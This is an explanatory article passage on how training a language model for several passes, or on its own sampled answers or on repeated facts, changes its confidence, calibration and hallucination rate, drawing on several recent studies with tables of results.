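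| Confidence | Preferred answer is right | One sampled answer is right | At least one of 16 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% | above 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 60% | 60% | 61% |

*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that as a model was fine-tuned for more passes on competition maths problems, the share of problems it solved in at least one of many attempts fell, and many of its highly confident answers were wrong. The paper attributes the fall to overconfidence. An overconfident version of a model does better than a less confident version with one sample, because it nearly always gives its preferred answer, but with 16 samples it mostly repeats its mistakes.

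Kopiczko and colleagues mostly saw the reverse. Between 1 and 32 passes, the share of questions that Olmo3-7B solved in at least one attempt rose from 40.1% to 73.7%. Finishing more answers would cause such a rise, but sharper probabilities alone would not. For Qwen3-8B, however, the share fell from 70.9% to 61.6% between 16 and 32 passes, while average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. By then the model was probably finishing most of its answers, so the harm from overconfidence could show.

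### Training a model on its own answers

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested the effect of a second pass more directly. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, answer 3,000 trivia and general-knowledge questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. They repeated this for five rounds, each starting from the latest version of the model.

In principle, this shouldn't change the model's confidence systematically. If y is an answer drawn from the model's own distribution p, then

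E[∇ ln p(y)] = ∇ Σ_y p(y) = 0

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. This is the earlier argument about fresh labels, with the model itself as the data source.

The standard procedure breaks this rule in two ways. It trains on each answer twice, and the second time the answer is no longer a fresh sample from the model. It also uses top-p sampling, which here samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. When a single token has at least 95%, the model always picks it, which happened at 73% of steps in the first version and 90% in the last. So the answers are less varied than the model's real distribution, and training on them narrows that distribution further.

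Sumit and colleagues tracked the average entropy of the tokens in the model's answers. Under the standard procedure it fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats over four rounds, so the model kept an average of 79.5% of its entropy each round. They also tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. It was overconfident from the start, with an average confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 57.3%, so they first fitted a temperature (about 10.5) and kept it fixed. The last column gives the gap between average confidence and accuracy after five rounds.

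| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling (standard) | 79.5% | +4.9 points |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p sampling | 88.1% | −0.3 points |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% | −1.7 points |
| Two passes, full sampling (one run) | 85.6% | +2.6 points |
| One pass, full sampling (one run) | 100.3% | −7.3 points |

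The runs in the second and third rows made the same number of updates, so the difference between 88.1% and 94.4% isn't due to the amount of training. It could come from repetition or, as in the image experiments, from the smaller number of distinct examples. But halving the training, with fewer answers each still used twice, had already raised the figure from 79.5% to 88.1%, more than half of the total improvement.

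For calibration, the single pass had no clear advantage over the shorter training with two passes. Both ended with average confidence close to accuracy, and the small difference between them is within the variation across the three runs of each. With the original temperature, the final ECE was 9.1% for the single pass, 8.3% for two passes over half the answers and 9.0% for the standard procedure. Average confidence can change by several points with little effect on ECE when most of the ECE comes from errors at different confidence levels.

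In the last row of the table, a single pass over fully sampled answers kept the entropy of the model's answers almost exactly constant, as the equation predicts, but the model became underconfident by 7.3 points on multiple-choice questions. The equation applies only to the distribution that produced the training answers, not to the probabilities of option letters, so preserving output entropy on one task doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence on another. Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already expects makes it more confident, while shifting the weight of training towards tokens it is unsure of makes it less confident. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one run.

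The second pass also seems to have harmed the ranking of the model's most confident answers. Under the standard procedure, accuracy on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, while overall accuracy barely changed. Average precision, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones and gives most weight to the top of the ranking, fell from 0.782 to 0.741. With a single pass, it stayed at 0.781. Repetition therefore did more than raise average confidence, and a single temperature can't be relied on to restore the ranking.

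### Repeating selected facts

Miscalibration from repetition might sometimes be useful. According to Uzunoglu and colleagues, Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, a language model's rate of false statements satisfies

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − calibration error − small terms

Here the monofact rate is the share of training documents whose fact appears only once. If 20% of the documents contain such facts, about 20% of new documents should contain facts the model has never seen. A calibrated model assigns a total probability of about 20% to unseen statements. When the facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, nearly all unseen statements are false, so the model must state falsehoods about 20% of the time. A calibration error of 0.05 would lower the minimum rate of falsehoods to about 15%.

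Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to exploit this by repeating some of the training facts in simulations where the true distribution was known. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which repeats part of their work, describes the model as a bigram model, one that predicts each token from only the token before it. Such a model can produce a false statement by joining the start of one fact to the end of another.

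Suppose the model learns that Scott directed *Alien* and Spielberg directed *Jaws* from a source that mentions both facts equally often. After the word "directed", the model no longer has any record of which director was named. The table shows what happens when the fact about Scott is counted ten times.

| Statement | True frequency | Each fact counted once | Scott's fact counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
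| Scott directed *Alien* | 50% | 25% | 82.6% |
| Spielberg directed *Jaws* | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| Scott directed *Jaws* | 0% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Spielberg directed *Alien* | 0% | 25% | 8.3% |

When each fact counts once, half of the model's statements are false. The model is still calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because it assigns a probability of 25% to each of four statements whose actual frequencies average 25%. Repeating one fact reduces the share of false statements to 16.5%, but the model becomes badly overconfident about *Alien* and almost never mentions *Jaws*.

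In the simulations, giving extra weight to just 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination in some cases while raising calibration error. The benefit was largest when many facts appeared only once. The 2026 replication found a smaller effect, which did not grow steadily as more facts were repeated. It also found that adding the noise used in differentially private training increased hallucination. Calibration error therefore reduces hallucination only if it moves probability towards true statements, and random noise moves probability away from them.

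The repetition in Miao and Kearns also differs from making several passes over the whole dataset, because it changed the relative frequencies of the facts. A bigram model only counts, so ten passes would multiply every count by ten and leave every probability unchanged. The closest parallel in pretraining to what Miao and Kearns did is a dataset that contains some documents many times, and even a single pass over it could make a model overconfident about those documents.

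### How far fine-tuning resembles pretraining

The repetition in these experiments is extreme by the standards of pretraining. Chai and Xiong's measure of repetition, z, was 42 for the model that Ni and colleagues pretrained for 64 passes. It was above 200,000 when Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 128 passes over 400 examples of at most 10,000 tokens each. The formula wasn't fitted to anything like this, but it shows how much more easily a large model can memorize a fine-tuning set than a pretraining corpus. Even if three or ten passes harm calibration in fine-tuning, the same number over a trillion tokens won't necessarily do so.

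A model trained from scratch on 400 examples could not solve competition problems after any number of passes, but Olmo3-7B could because pretraining had already given it most of the necessary ability. Fine-tuning can therefore cause heavy memorization without ruining benchmark accuracy, even though the same memorization would leave a newly trained model useless. As a result, the loss of calibration may look like the only harm.

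Some of the models were also miscalibrated before they were trained on any repeated examples. Qwen3-1.7B needed a temperature of 10.5 on multiple-choice questions at the start of the self-training experiment. Like gpt-oss-20b, it had already been through post-training, which can break calibration. Experiments that start from such models show how repetition changes confidence that is already distorted. By contrast, a base model starting its second pass over a large corpus usually has next-token probabilities that are close to calibrated, and the corpus is still too large for it to memorize most of the text.
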